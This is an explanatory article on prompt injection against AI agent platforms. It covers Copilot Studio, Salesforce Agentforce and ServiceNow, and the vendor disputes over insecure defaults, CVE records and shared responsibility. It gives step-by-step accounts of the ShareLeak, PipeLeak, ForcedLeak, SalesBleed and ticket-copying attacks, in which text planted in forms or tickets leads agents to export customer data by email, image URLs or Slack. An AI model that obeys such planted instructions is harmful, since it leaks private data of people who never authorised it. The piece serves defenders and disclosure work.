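# Insecure defaults in AI agent platforms and the disputes over who must fix them

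## AI agent platforms, default settings and vulnerability records

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or an email action, to carry out a task. An agent platform is a product on which companies build and run agents, often with little or no code. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Agent Studio are well-known examples. All three are hosted services, so the vendor runs the software and can change it for every customer at once.

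Many agents on these platforms have access to private data and also read text from strangers in web forms, emails or support tickets. Security researchers have shown that such text can hijack an agent. When the hijack works with the product's default settings, vendors and researchers often disagree over whether the product is defective or the customer set it up badly.

### What an agent consists of

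The people who build agents, whom Microsoft calls makers, are often not programmers. Copilot Studio began as Power Virtual Agents, a tool for chatbots that followed fixed conversation paths. Its users now write instructions in plain language and pick tools from a catalogue that holds more than a thousand ready-made connectors to other software, according to BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*. Microsoft warns that such platforms let "non-technical users" build and deploy agents without a central security review. ServiceNow is somewhat stricter and requires builders to have an administrator role, according to its *Create an AI agent*, although it also advertises building agents in natural language.

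In a hypothetical company that sells office furniture, a salesperson with no security training has built an agent to handle entries from the website's public contact form. The agent can read the customer database and send email.

The event that starts an agent is called its trigger. A chatbot's trigger is a user's message. The furniture company's agent starts when a new form entry arrives, so nobody at the company needs to be at a keyboard. The salesperson has also written instructions telling the agent to look up the customer first, answer questions about orders, and forward complaints to the account manager. The agent's data source is the customer database. Its tools are a lookup action and an email action, and the model chooses between them based on a short description of each.

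The last part, and the easiest to overlook, is the identity under which the agent acts. An agent that opens a database needs an account with permission to do so. It can use the account of whoever is talking to it (end-user credentials) or of the person who built it (maker credentials). In Copilot Studio, automatic triggers can use only the maker's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. The salesperson's account can open every customer's record, so the agent can too.

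### One form entry, step by step

On an ordinary day a customer asks when her desks will arrive.

1. The website stores her name, email address and message as a new row in a table.
2. The trigger detects the row and sends the agent a payload, a block of text with the contents of the row. In Copilot Studio the payload can also carry instructions. For a new database row the standard text tells the agent to use the content of the row.
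3. The platform assembles everything the model will read: the salesperson's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and the payload.
4. The model outputs a request to run the lookup tool with the customer's email address. The platform runs it under the salesperson's identity and adds the customer's record to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and outputs a request to run the email tool, complete with recipient, subject and body. The platform sends the email.

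Now a stranger fills in the same form. Below an ordinary question in the message box, the stranger writes instructions for the agent to fetch other customers' records and send them to an outside address. The website stores the row, the trigger fires and the platform assembles the text as before. If the model follows the instructions, it requests a lookup of many customers instead of one, and then an email to the stranger. Every component has worked as designed, and the stranger has not stolen a password. In January, Microsoft (2026) described the same pattern, in which manipulated text leads an agent to misuse its tools "without directly compromising the underlying systems".

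This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content an agent will read, rather than giving them to the agent directly, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The furniture company is invented, but the design is common. In *A Copilot Studio Story*, Sharbat (2025) rebuilt a simplified version of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made and Microsoft had showcased. The rebuilt agent read a public inbox, looked up customers in Salesforce and sent email. A single message to the inbox made it email the names of its internal knowledge sources to an outsider. Researchers have also attacked real agents through web forms.

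### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The problem starts when the platform assembles the model's input. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are words or fragments of words. The model reads this single sequence, so the salesperson's instructions and the stranger's message arrive in the same format. A maker can put markers around the form text or add a sentence telling the model to ignore commands inside it, but these are also tokens in the sequence. They make the model less likely to obey the stranger but don't rule it out.

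Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the process as a formula:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here a_t is the agent's next action and f is the model. The prompt that began the task is p, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the agent's memory, which includes its standing instructions. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution that depends on all of these. The formula has no term for who wrote which words or whether they had the authority to give orders. Copilot Studio's case is arguably worse, because the stranger's payload reaches the agent as a message, where a user's request would normally be.

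To check an action properly, a platform would need to know which piece of input caused it. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify that input, but they present it as an ideal. The information is not explicitly available, so a defender has to infer it from the workings of the neural network.

Searching the form for anything that looks like a command doesn't help either, because people use contact forms to ask for things. A customer who has changed jobs may ask the furniture company to send a copy of her last invoice to a new address, and a thief may type the same sentence about somebody else's invoice. Siu and colleagues accordingly define indirect prompt injection by its context, which a filter cannot determine from the wording alone. The agent must have followed instructions from a source with no authority to give them, and the resulting action must fail to serve the task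 the user intended.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the analogy is more useful for explaining the attack than for preventing it.

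### The three conditions for data theft

A hijacked agent is not always able to leak anything. Willison's 2025 article named three capabilities that together make theft possible, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted input, meaning text that an outsider can write and the agent will read
- a way to send data out.

The furniture company's agent has all three: the customer database, the public form and the email tool. Without the database, there would be nothing worth stealing. If the form accepted entries only from staff, an outsider would have no way to reach the agent. If the agent could only draft replies for a person to check, the stolen records would not leave the company unless that person sent them. An agent that lacks any of the three is hard to use for stealing data, but it can still do harm, for example by deleting records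 on a stranger's orders.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. Willison points out that an agent can do this without email, by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for someone to click. Data can also leak within a company's own software. In a test on ServiceNow by the security company AppOmni, an agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into a ticket belonging to a low-privileged user, who had planted the instructions there and then read the copied text. Willison found that most vendors who have fixed such flaws blocked the exfiltration route but left the model just as susceptible to planted instructions.

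### The defaults that decide whether the conditions meet

The maker chooses the agent's purpose and tools. Much of the rest depends on the platform's default settings for those tools, and six kinds matter most.

Authentication settings determine whether people must sign in before they can chat with an agent. In Copilot Studio, anyone with the link can use an agent that has no authentication, and Microsoft notes that older "classic" chatbots have none by default. For newer agents, Microsoft encourages makers to use its own sign-in service, and it is previewing a control that lets administrators forbid unauthenticated agents. None of this would protect the furniture company, because the stranger never chats with the agent and the form has to be public.

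Since October 2025, administrators of Copilot Studio lite, the simplified version of Copilot Studio, have been able to limit who may share an agent with the whole organisation. By default, all users can do so, according to the Microsoft notice republished in itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*. Wide sharing matters more when an agent runs with its maker's permissions, because every colleague who uses it then acts with those permissions. ServiceNow has separate settings for who may invoke an agent and what data it can reach, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products.

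The default for agent identity therefore matters, and accounts of it conflict. In February, Microsoft (2026) stated that tools in Copilot Studio use end-user credentials unless the maker changes them, and that changing them triggers a warning. BeyondTrust's researchers reported that the product often preselects the maker's credentials. The default for administrators is clearer, because Microsoft documents that both options are available. An administrator can block maker credentials, but agents that run in the background then fail because no user is present to sign in. The furniture company would have to choose between blocking maker credentials and keeping its agent running.

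Agent-to-agent discovery lets one agent find and call on another. If the company also has an invoicing agent that can export payment records, and the form agent can reach it, a stranger who hijacks the form agent can use both. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* explains that any agent in Copilot Studio can connect to another in the same environment by default, though a maker must add the connection and either own the second agent or have been given access to it. ServiceNow's arrangement is looser, as AppOmni found that agents published to the same channel automatically join one team and can discover each other. The platform then picks a suitable teammate during the task.

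When a maker adds a workflow to an agent in Copilot Studio, the default setting lets the model supply the value of each input, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*. The maker can use a fixed value or a formula instead. If the workflow sends email and the recipient is an input, the default lets the model choose any recipient, whereas a formula could restrict replies to the address already in the customer's record.

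The last kind is human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before it runs. In those same Copilot Studio workflows, the option to ask the end user first is off by default. It relies on a chat, so it is poorly suited to an agent triggered by a form. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry from September, describes a switch for each tool, then still in development, that pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses. ServiceNow already has a "supervised" mode that makers can choose for each tool. It also has a property that lets whole workflows run without supervision, which is off by default, the safer setting.

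### Coding error, insecure default or misconfiguration

Suppose the furniture company loses its customer records through the form. Perhaps the salesperson had limited the email tool to company addresses, but a fault in the platform's address check let the tool send email to an outside address. That is a coding error, because the software failed to do what its designers intended. The vendor has to patch it, and hardly anyone would blame the salesperson.

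If the address check works correctly but ships switched off, and the salesperson left it off, the problem is an insecure default. The code does what the vendor intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. The vendor could ship the check switched on, but this would break agents that need to write to outsiders. Each customer could also switch it on, if someone there knows it exists.

If the check was instead on by default, and the salesperson read a clear warning but turned it off because replies to customers kept bouncing, then the platform's customer misconfigured it.

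Real cases tend to mix the last two. The salesperson connected the customer database to a public form, using ordinary features for an ordinary purpose. The theft required that connection as well as the open recipient field and missing approval step that came with the product. Vendors' labels do not settle which category applies. Microsoft's February post lists ten common "misconfigurations", including an agent that runs on its maker's credentials, but it also explains that makers use this setup partly because it is "the default setting of certain tools".

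### How researchers and vendors report and record flaws

A researcher who discovers the weakness in the furniture company's agent would normally report it privately to the platform's vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the two sides agree on a date to publish an advisory. Until then, the researcher stays silent, often under what is called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list these as common elements of disclosure policies but do not require any particular policy. If the vendor replies that there is nothing to fix because the customer chose the wrong settings, the researcher has no patch to wait for and less reason to keep quiet.

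A flaw that counts as a vulnerability can receive an ID from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international programme that catalogues publicly disclosed flaws. For example, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data by sending an email. Each ID has a CVE Record, which describes the flaw and the affected product and links to public references. The shared ID lets vendors, customers and researchers confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It gives separate guidance on whether a risky default fits that definition.

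CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within an approved scope. Many are software vendors that cover their own products. Others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first opportunity to assign an ID. For a flaw in an agent platform, that CNA is often the platform's vendor, which is then the first to decide whether its own product has a defect it would have to admit.

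FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage follows. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 7.5, or "high", if anyone on the internet can exploit it without an account, special difficulty or help from a victim, and if it exposes all the confidential data in one system but does no other damage. The furniture company's form fits that description. If an employee had to click to approve each email before it was sent, the score would fall to 6.5, or "medium". A single default can therefore change a flaw's rating even when the model's underlying weakness is the same.

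## How similar flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce got different verdicts

On 15 April 2026 the startup Capsule Security published two attacks, ShareLeak on Microsoft Copilot Studio and PipeLeak on Salesforce Agentforce. Both are much like the attack on the invented furniture company. A stranger fills in a form, and an agent later emails customer data to an outside address. By the time Capsule published them, Microsoft had accepted ShareLeak as a vulnerability in its own product, patched it and assigned it a CVE ID. Salesforce accepted that a stranger's text could hijack its agent, but it called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and did not assign a CVE ID.

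Two trade publications covered the findings that day. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) draws on disclosures that Capsule shared before publication. VentureBeat also interviewed Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, for *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). The site diyhaven858 hosts an early copy of the VentureBeat article.

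### ShareLeak: from a SharePoint form to an Outlook email

Capsule tested a Copilot Studio agent that processed submissions to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing a company's documents and lists. The public could write in the form's comments field. The agent could also look up customers in other SharePoint lists and send email through Outlook.

Capsule's researchers, playing the attacker, typed instructions into the comments field. Part of the text imitated a system message, the format in which a model receives its standing instructions. According to Capsule, Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's real instructions without sanitizing it. The model treated the imitation as a real system message and abandoned its original task. It looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the connected lists, then requested an Outlook email to the attacker with those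 details in it, and the platform sent it.

One of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. VentureBeat reported that data loss prevention software, which blocks transfers of sensitive data that break a company's rules, was not triggered because the email went out through a legitimate Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that the model had become a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program that misuses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who has none.

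Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after the discovery. CSO Online noted that customers had nothing to install because Copilot Studio is a hosted service. VentureBeat advised companies whose agents start from SharePoint forms to check the period between 24 November and 15 January for signs of theft. But an attacker could have found the flaw before Capsule did, so a cautious company would look further back.

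### What Microsoft put on record

Microsoft wrote the CVE Record for ShareLeak, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (MITRE, 2026), because it is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. The citation credits MITRE, the non-profit organisation that hosts the records. Microsoft reserved the identifier, CVE-2026-21520, on 30 December 2025 and published the record on 22 January 2026, a week after the patch.

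According to the one-sentence description, an attacker without an account could view sensitive information in Copilot Studio over a network. There is no mention of forms, email or prompt injection. A copy of Microsoft's advisory data in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) has the same sentence. Until Capsule's findings came out almost twelve weeks later, a customer who read the record had little way to tell which agents had been at risk.

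Microsoft scored the flaw 7.5, or "high", on the CVSS scale, the same score the furniture company's form would receive. The score does not account for an agent sending unauthorised email from inside a company. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" on its own severity scale. On 24 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that recorded no exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

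In the record, Microsoft also classified the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses. A product has this weakness when it fails to neutralise special elements in outside text before the text becomes part of a command. The classification matters to the dispute over responsibility because it places the fault in the product rather than in the customer's setup. It describes the mechanism less well, because a comment in plain English contains no special characters for a platform to neutralise.

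Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign ShareLeak an ID "highly unusual". Microsoft had assigned one to EchoLeak in 2025, with a score of 9.3, but that flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a finished assistant rather than a platform on which customers build their own agents. stack.watch's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* partly supports Capsule's description, listing two IDs for Copilot Studio in 2024, none in 2025 and only ShareLeak's in 2026.

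Before ShareLeak, Microsoft had already fixed at least one serious hijack of a Copilot Studio agent. In *AgentFlayer*, researchers at the security company Zenity described an attack that extracted data from an agent they had built, without any click from a victim. Microsoft rated it critical and issued a fix within two months. Zenity's tests indicated that the fix was mainly a filter for the specific text the researchers had used. Microsoft therefore accepted responsibility for fixing that attack too, but apparently didn't give it a public ID. It did give ShareLeak one, although a single case is weak evidence of a lasting change in policy.

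### Whether the ShareLeak patch failed

VentureBeat's headline mentions the patch before the leak, which can wrongly suggest that data continued to escape after 15 January. Claw Times, a news site that summarised the coverage, read it that way. It put the ShareLeak story under a heading about a patch that didn't hold and reported that Microsoft's "four-month-old patch" had not fully prevented exfiltration.

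The articles Claw Times relied on do not support this. VentureBeat says the leak happened "during Capsule's testing", when a safety mechanism flagged the request but did not stop it. CSO Online gives the same account and reports that Microsoft patched the issue after Capsule disclosed it. Neither article describes a test of the patched service. VentureBeat also advises checking for theft up to 15 January, which would make little sense if the attack had still worked after that date. The patch was three months old at the time, not four.

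The evidence therefore favours the plain reading that data left during the original tests and Microsoft then closed the route. It doesn't establish how the patched service would handle a differently worded comment. As Zenity found with the earlier filter, a patch can stop the reported attack and still miss a similar one.

### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Salesforce had dealt with a hijack through the same kind of form seven months before PipeLeak became public. Noma Security published that attack, ForcedLeak, on 25 September 2025. It used Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that puts a contact form on a company's website. Each entry is stored as a lead, or possible customer, in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, alongside records of existing customers and deals. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM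 Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the form's Description field holds about 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for an attacker's instructions.

The Hacker News (2025) and Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, set out the same sequence:

1. An attacker submits the form with instructions in the Description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead, in the words an employee would normally use.
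3. The agent carries out the employee's request and the attacker's instructions together.
4. It searches the CRM for sensitive information about leads.
5. It generates an image request that carries the results to a server outside the company.

The image in the last step was only a way to send the data out. To display an image, a browser has to contact the image's web address. If an agent writes stolen data into that address, the browser sends the data to whoever owns the server there. Noma ran such a server to log the requests as they arrived.

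Salesforce tried to prevent this with a content security policy, which restricts the domains from which a page may load content. One domain on the policy's list of allowed addresses had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, The Hacker News reported. The policy still allowed data to be sent there. ForcedLeak thus combined a model that followed an outsider's instructions with an ordinary maintenance lapse. The lapse was hard to blame on customers, and BeyondMachines located it within Salesforce's own infrastructure.

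Noma reported the attack on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses for Agentforce. It also regained control of the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce declined to answer The Register's questions about the case, according to a copy of that outlet's article on updategamers (2025).

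*ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) explained that the fix kept agents from sending their output to untrusted URLs. An email can carry a list of customers without containing a URL, so a check designed for links and images would not stop it. The form still accepted text from anyone, and the agent still read that text, so an attacker only had to send the data out by another route. Willison had observed that vendors generally respond this way, blocking a route out while leaving the agent exposed to malicious text.

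### PipeLeak: from one lead to a bulk export

In the attack Capsule demonstrated, an attacker put instructions in a public lead form, again without an account. When an employee later asked an Agentforce agent to review the lead, the agent treated the instructions as part of the task. It retrieved records with the GetLeadsInformation function and emailed them out.

Capsule showed that the agent could fetch many lead records, not only the one containing the instructions, and send them in bulk, so one form entry was enough to export a large part of a database. The employee who had started the agent saw no sign that data was leaving. Paz told VentureBeat that the researchers never ran into a limit and that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". His claim goes beyond the demonstration that CSO Online described, which involved lead records. How much more an attacker could take would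 depend on what else a company let its agent read.

According to Capsule's account in CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but described the exfiltration route as "configuration-specific" and pointed to the approval step that customers could switch on. On this view, data could leave because a customer had given an agent an email tool without requiring anyone to approve its emails. Salesforce assigned no CVE ID and had issued no public advisory when Capsule published. Whether it should have assigned one depends on how the CVE rules treat insecure defaults.

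Capsule rejected both the remedy and the label. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," Paz told VentureBeat. An agent saves a company's staff little work if they have to approve every step. Capsule's researchers also argued that the deeper problem was insecure defaults, and that a product meant for automation should not let text from outsiders redefine an agent's goals.

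Paz's objection to requiring approval for every operation is strong, but Salesforce could have stopped PipeLeak by requiring approval only before the agent sent an email. The agent could still have searched and summarised leads without interruption. A salesperson who reviewed fifty leads and wrote to three of them would have had three messages to confirm. Approval is also more practical in PipeLeak than for an agent started by a form submission when nobody is around, because an employee is already talking to the agent and can answer its question. People might still approve emails without reading them carefully.

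The complaint about defaults is harder to answer. Salesforce had an approval step that could interrupt the theft, but had left it off by default. Customers would see no reason to turn it on unless they knew about the danger. They may have known about ForcedLeak, but the publicity around it concerned web addresses and a domain, and Salesforce had fixed both.

### Salesforce changes the approval default

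Salesforce's position changed within hours. After VentureBeat published its article, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human approval was now on by default for email-based agent actions. Claw Times reported the statement and credited it to VentureBeat, though the early text of VentureBeat's article contains only the recommendation to use human approval. Claw Times also misread the story of Microsoft's patch, so its report calls for some caution, but a spokesperson's quotation is harder to garble than a headline. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also reported that both companies had addressed their flaws.

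The statement leaves open whether a new default would apply to every existing agent or only to agents that customers create afterwards, and whether customers could switch it off.

Even so, the change weakens the practical side of Salesforce's first answer. Salesforce could remove the exposure, at least for email, by reversing its own setting, even for customers who did nothing, so the exposure did not depend purely on customers' choices. Salesforce did not thereby admit that the old setting was a defect. Companies often make products safer without conceding that the earlier version was faulty, and Salesforce did not announce a CVE ID with the change.

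The new default covered email, but researchers soon found other ways to extract data. On 1 June Zenity reported a group of flaws to Salesforce that it later published as SalesBleed. The attack again began with a Web-to-Lead entry that an employee asked Agentforce to process. This time the data left through web addresses, the route that Salesforce had closed after ForcedLeak. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the Trusted URLs check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an attacker could get an unapproved address past it. Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the browser had already sent the data.

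SalesBleed also involved Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. Slack fetches any link in a message to build a preview, and that request could send stolen data out without anyone clicking the link. Agentforce's action for replying to Slack threads could also post messages without approval or a clear sign of who had initiated them, so an outsider could use a company's own agent to send its staff deceptive messages. The email default did not prevent this, because posting to Slack was a separate action with its own settings.

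*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Salesforce fixed the address check in August. Zenity confirmed the last of the Slack fixes on 21 September. Risky Slack actions now require a user's confirmation by default, according to Antipov. This was the second time within a year that Salesforce had made an optional approval step the default, each time for the kind of action that researchers had just abused. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) notes that SalesBleed has no CVE ID either.

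Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Microsoft's products as well as Salesforce's. On 3 December, a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything.

### What Capsule stood to gain

Capsule sells security software that examines each of an agent's tool calls before the platform runs it and can block the call. The company came out of stealth on the day it published ShareLeak and PipeLeak, and timed the announcement of a $7 million funding round to coincide. It stood to benefit from the attention. It also had a stake in the argument over approval, because a customer who is satisfied with Salesforce's free approval step has less reason to pay for Capsule's automatic checks.

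Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, doubts Capsule's alternative. He told VentureBeat that analysing an agent's intent "cannot always work", and favoured monitoring what agents do. CrowdStrike sells software for that purpose, so it has a commercial interest in this position.

Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak and published a record of it, and Salesforce said it had remediated a specific scenario, so the core findings do not depend on Capsule's word. Capsule is the main source for several details of PipeLeak, including that the export had no limit and that the employee got no warning. Capsule also reported the phrase "configuration-specific," which may have been part of a longer explanation, from a private exchange with Salesforce. The phrase is consistent with the advice to use approval and with the absence of a CVE ID.

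### The two cases side by side

| | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Untrusted input | Comments field of a SharePoint form | Public lead form |
| What starts the agent | A form submission | An employee's request to review the lead |
| Data exposed | Customer details in connected SharePoint lists | Lead records, in bulk |
| Exit route | Email through Outlook | Email through the agent's own email action |
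| Vendor's label | Information disclosure vulnerability, rated critical | Prompt injection acknowledged, exit route "configuration-specific" |
| CVE ID | CVE-2026-21520, CVSS score 7.5 | None when Capsule published |
| Change of default | None announced; Microsoft patched the service | Approval on by default for email actions, as Claw Times reported |

The clearest technical difference is that PipeLeak works only after an employee asks the agent to look at the lead, whereas a form submission alone can start an agent in Copilot Studio. A scorer could count the employee's request as user interaction, which would lower an otherwise identical CVSS score to 6.5. The request affects PipeLeak's severity, but it is no reason to call the flaw a configuration issue, because the employee is using the agent for its intended purpose.

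Both attacks depended partly on configuration. Someone had to connect the Copilot Studio agent to a public form, customer lists and Outlook, and give the Agentforce agent access to leads and email. Microsoft could have described the way ShareLeak got data out as configuration-specific on the same grounds. It classified other risky set-ups that way in its February list of "misconfigurations". Capsule traced both attacks to agents treating a stranger's text as a trusted instruction.

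Microsoft may have had unpublished reasons for its verdict. For instance, its engineers could have found a fault in how Copilot Studio combined the comment with the instructions, and the choice of CWE-77 hints at such a fault. If so, ShareLeak involved a coding error as well as a risky set-up, and the two verdicts are more consistent than they look. The one-sentence description in the CVE Record doesn't give anyone outside Microsoft enough detail to tell.

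The labels affected when customers could learn of the flaws. A company that tracks CVE Records could have learned in January that Copilot Studio had leaked data, even if the record explained little. Agentforce customers had neither a CVE Record nor a public Salesforce advisory. Unless Salesforce had warned them privately, they would have learned from the press in April that they needed to check their agents' emails.

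## Why vendors ship open defaults and call them the customer's choice

When Salesforce called PipeLeak's exit route "configuration-specific", it relied on the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the service and the customer secures whatever it builds and stores there. Cloud companies divided the work this way long before they sold agents, and they now apply the same division to prompt injection.

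### How providers divide responsibility with customers

The division makes sense for rented servers. When a company rents one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS looks after the buildings, hardware and network, which the company has no way to guard. The company looks after its own applications and data, because AWS can't know which employees should be able to open which files. AWS's *Prompt injection security* applies the same division to Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models. AWS secures the Bedrock service, but responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer".

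ServiceNow compares shared responsibility to a box that the company provides and secures, while the customer decides what to put in it and who can open it. Salesforce's *Security as a Shared Responsibility Between Provider and Customer* describes three layers. "Foundationals" are protections that Salesforce runs in the background for everyone. "Configurables" come with the product, but each customer enables them to suit its own preferences. One example is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity at login. "Enhanceables" are add-on security products.

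*Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide from OpenAI, is the fullest recent statement for agents. OpenAI writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". A provider that operates the agent platform takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The customer decides who may start an agent, which data it may read, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action. By that standard, the invented furniture company would be responsible for nearly every setting that exposed its database, including the ones the salesperson never opened.

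### The vendors' argument and the objections to it

Vendors' documents contain the parts of a reasonable argument for flexible defaults. An agent for customer service has to read messages from strangers. Only the customer knows which data and actions are appropriate for its business. The platform already has documented safeguards. Stricter defaults would break agents that people rely on. If all of this is true, a vendor that restricted everything by default would make its product worse for the many customers who had set it up sensibly.

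Agents clearly have to read what strangers write, since the furniture company's form would be useless otherwise. OpenAI tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted, and to prevent such text from authorising a consequential action by itself. A vendor could leave the form open and restrict the email tool, so that the agent can read a stranger's message but can't email arbitrary addresses unsupervised.

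The argument about what the customer knows is stronger, because a vendor can't tell whether sending a record to an outside address is theft or the agent's entire job. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at Futurum Group, made a similar argument in TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*. He said companies have to keep their data and access rights in order, and called this "an enterprise issue, not a ServiceNow issue". Even without knowing what a customer wants, a vendor has to choose a default for each setting, and it could choose the one that grants the least access. ServiceNow says it does this with its own agents, limiting their data access "to what's essential".

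ServiceNow can also point to real safeguards. Its *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) promises that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define" and lists access controls, detailed activity logs and Now Assist Guardian, a small language model that monitors for prompt injection. Some defaults are also strict. According to its *Building AI Agents Guide*, a builder must state who may invoke an agent, and workflows that combine several agents start in a supervised mode.

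Other defaults are looser. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a Guardian check, off by default, for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. A "kill switch" for runaway agents is set only to warn. An administrator would have to find both settings among dozens of properties, and documenting them does little for customers who haven't read about them. Documentation also doesn't establish that the safeguards work, and the AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluation or third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

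There is good evidence that stricter defaults could break existing agents. Microsoft, for example, warns that background agents fail without maker credentials. If a default changed overnight, a company's agent could be left waiting for approvals that nobody knew they had to give. This is a reason to exempt existing agents, but a vendor could still apply a stricter default to new ones. Salesforce twice turned on an approval step by default in 2026 after researchers had demonstrated an attack, so it evidently considered the disruption acceptable for the actions that needed approval.

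### Now Assist and the agents that recruit each other

Companies use ServiceNow largely to handle internal requests, such as a ticket reporting a broken laptop. Now Assist is its set of AI features, including agents. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, described how a weak Now Assist agent could recruit a stronger one on an attacker's behalf. Three default settings made this possible:

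- The language model behind the agents has to support agent discovery. Both of the models a customer could select did.
- Agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant, "often without users realizing it".
- Each agent has to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marks it as such when the customer publishes it.

A component called the Orchestrator does the recruiting in the background.

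For the ticket-copying test, Costello deployed two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. The first could read a ticket and summarise it. The second, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran. He also created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

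1. The low-privileged user opens a ticket and writes instructions in its description field.
2. The administrator has the first agent process the ticket.
3. The agent reads the description and takes the instructions as part of its task. They call for changing a record, so the platform brings in the Record Management agent.
4. The text of a confidential ticket ends up in the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user can read it.

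ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The platform's access rules barred the user from the confidential ticket but didn't stop the agents, which by default run with the privileges of whoever started them, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email information out of the company.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. It would not change anything else, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Costello didn't dispute that the behaviour was intended. In The Hacker News (2025), he said the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI", and he called the settings "easy to overlook".

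AppOmni even called the three settings "misconfigurations", although the customer had left them at their defaults. The company sells AgentGuard, which monitors for risky settings and suspicious agent behaviour, so the idea that customers must manage their own configuration suits AppOmni's business as well as ServiceNow's position.

Tool supervision might fairly count as the customer's choice. AppOmni wrote that these attacks succeed only when an agent's tools run without supervision, and ServiceNow lets makers choose supervision for each tool. If the Record Management agent's update tool was supervised by default, someone had to turn supervision off before the attack could work. TechRadar reported that the attack needs the platform's default setup, which suggests the tool was unsupervised by default. But in AppOmni's later research, the same agent's tool for creating records was supervised.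 There is firm evidence that the discovery settings were defaults, but weaker evidence that the defaults alone were enough for the attack to work.

### BodySnatcher, which ServiceNow did treat as a vulnerability

Costello had reported another flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and AppOmni published it in January 2026 as BodySnatcher. An attacker with no account could pose as an employee and give an agent orders directly, without hiding instructions in a ticket.

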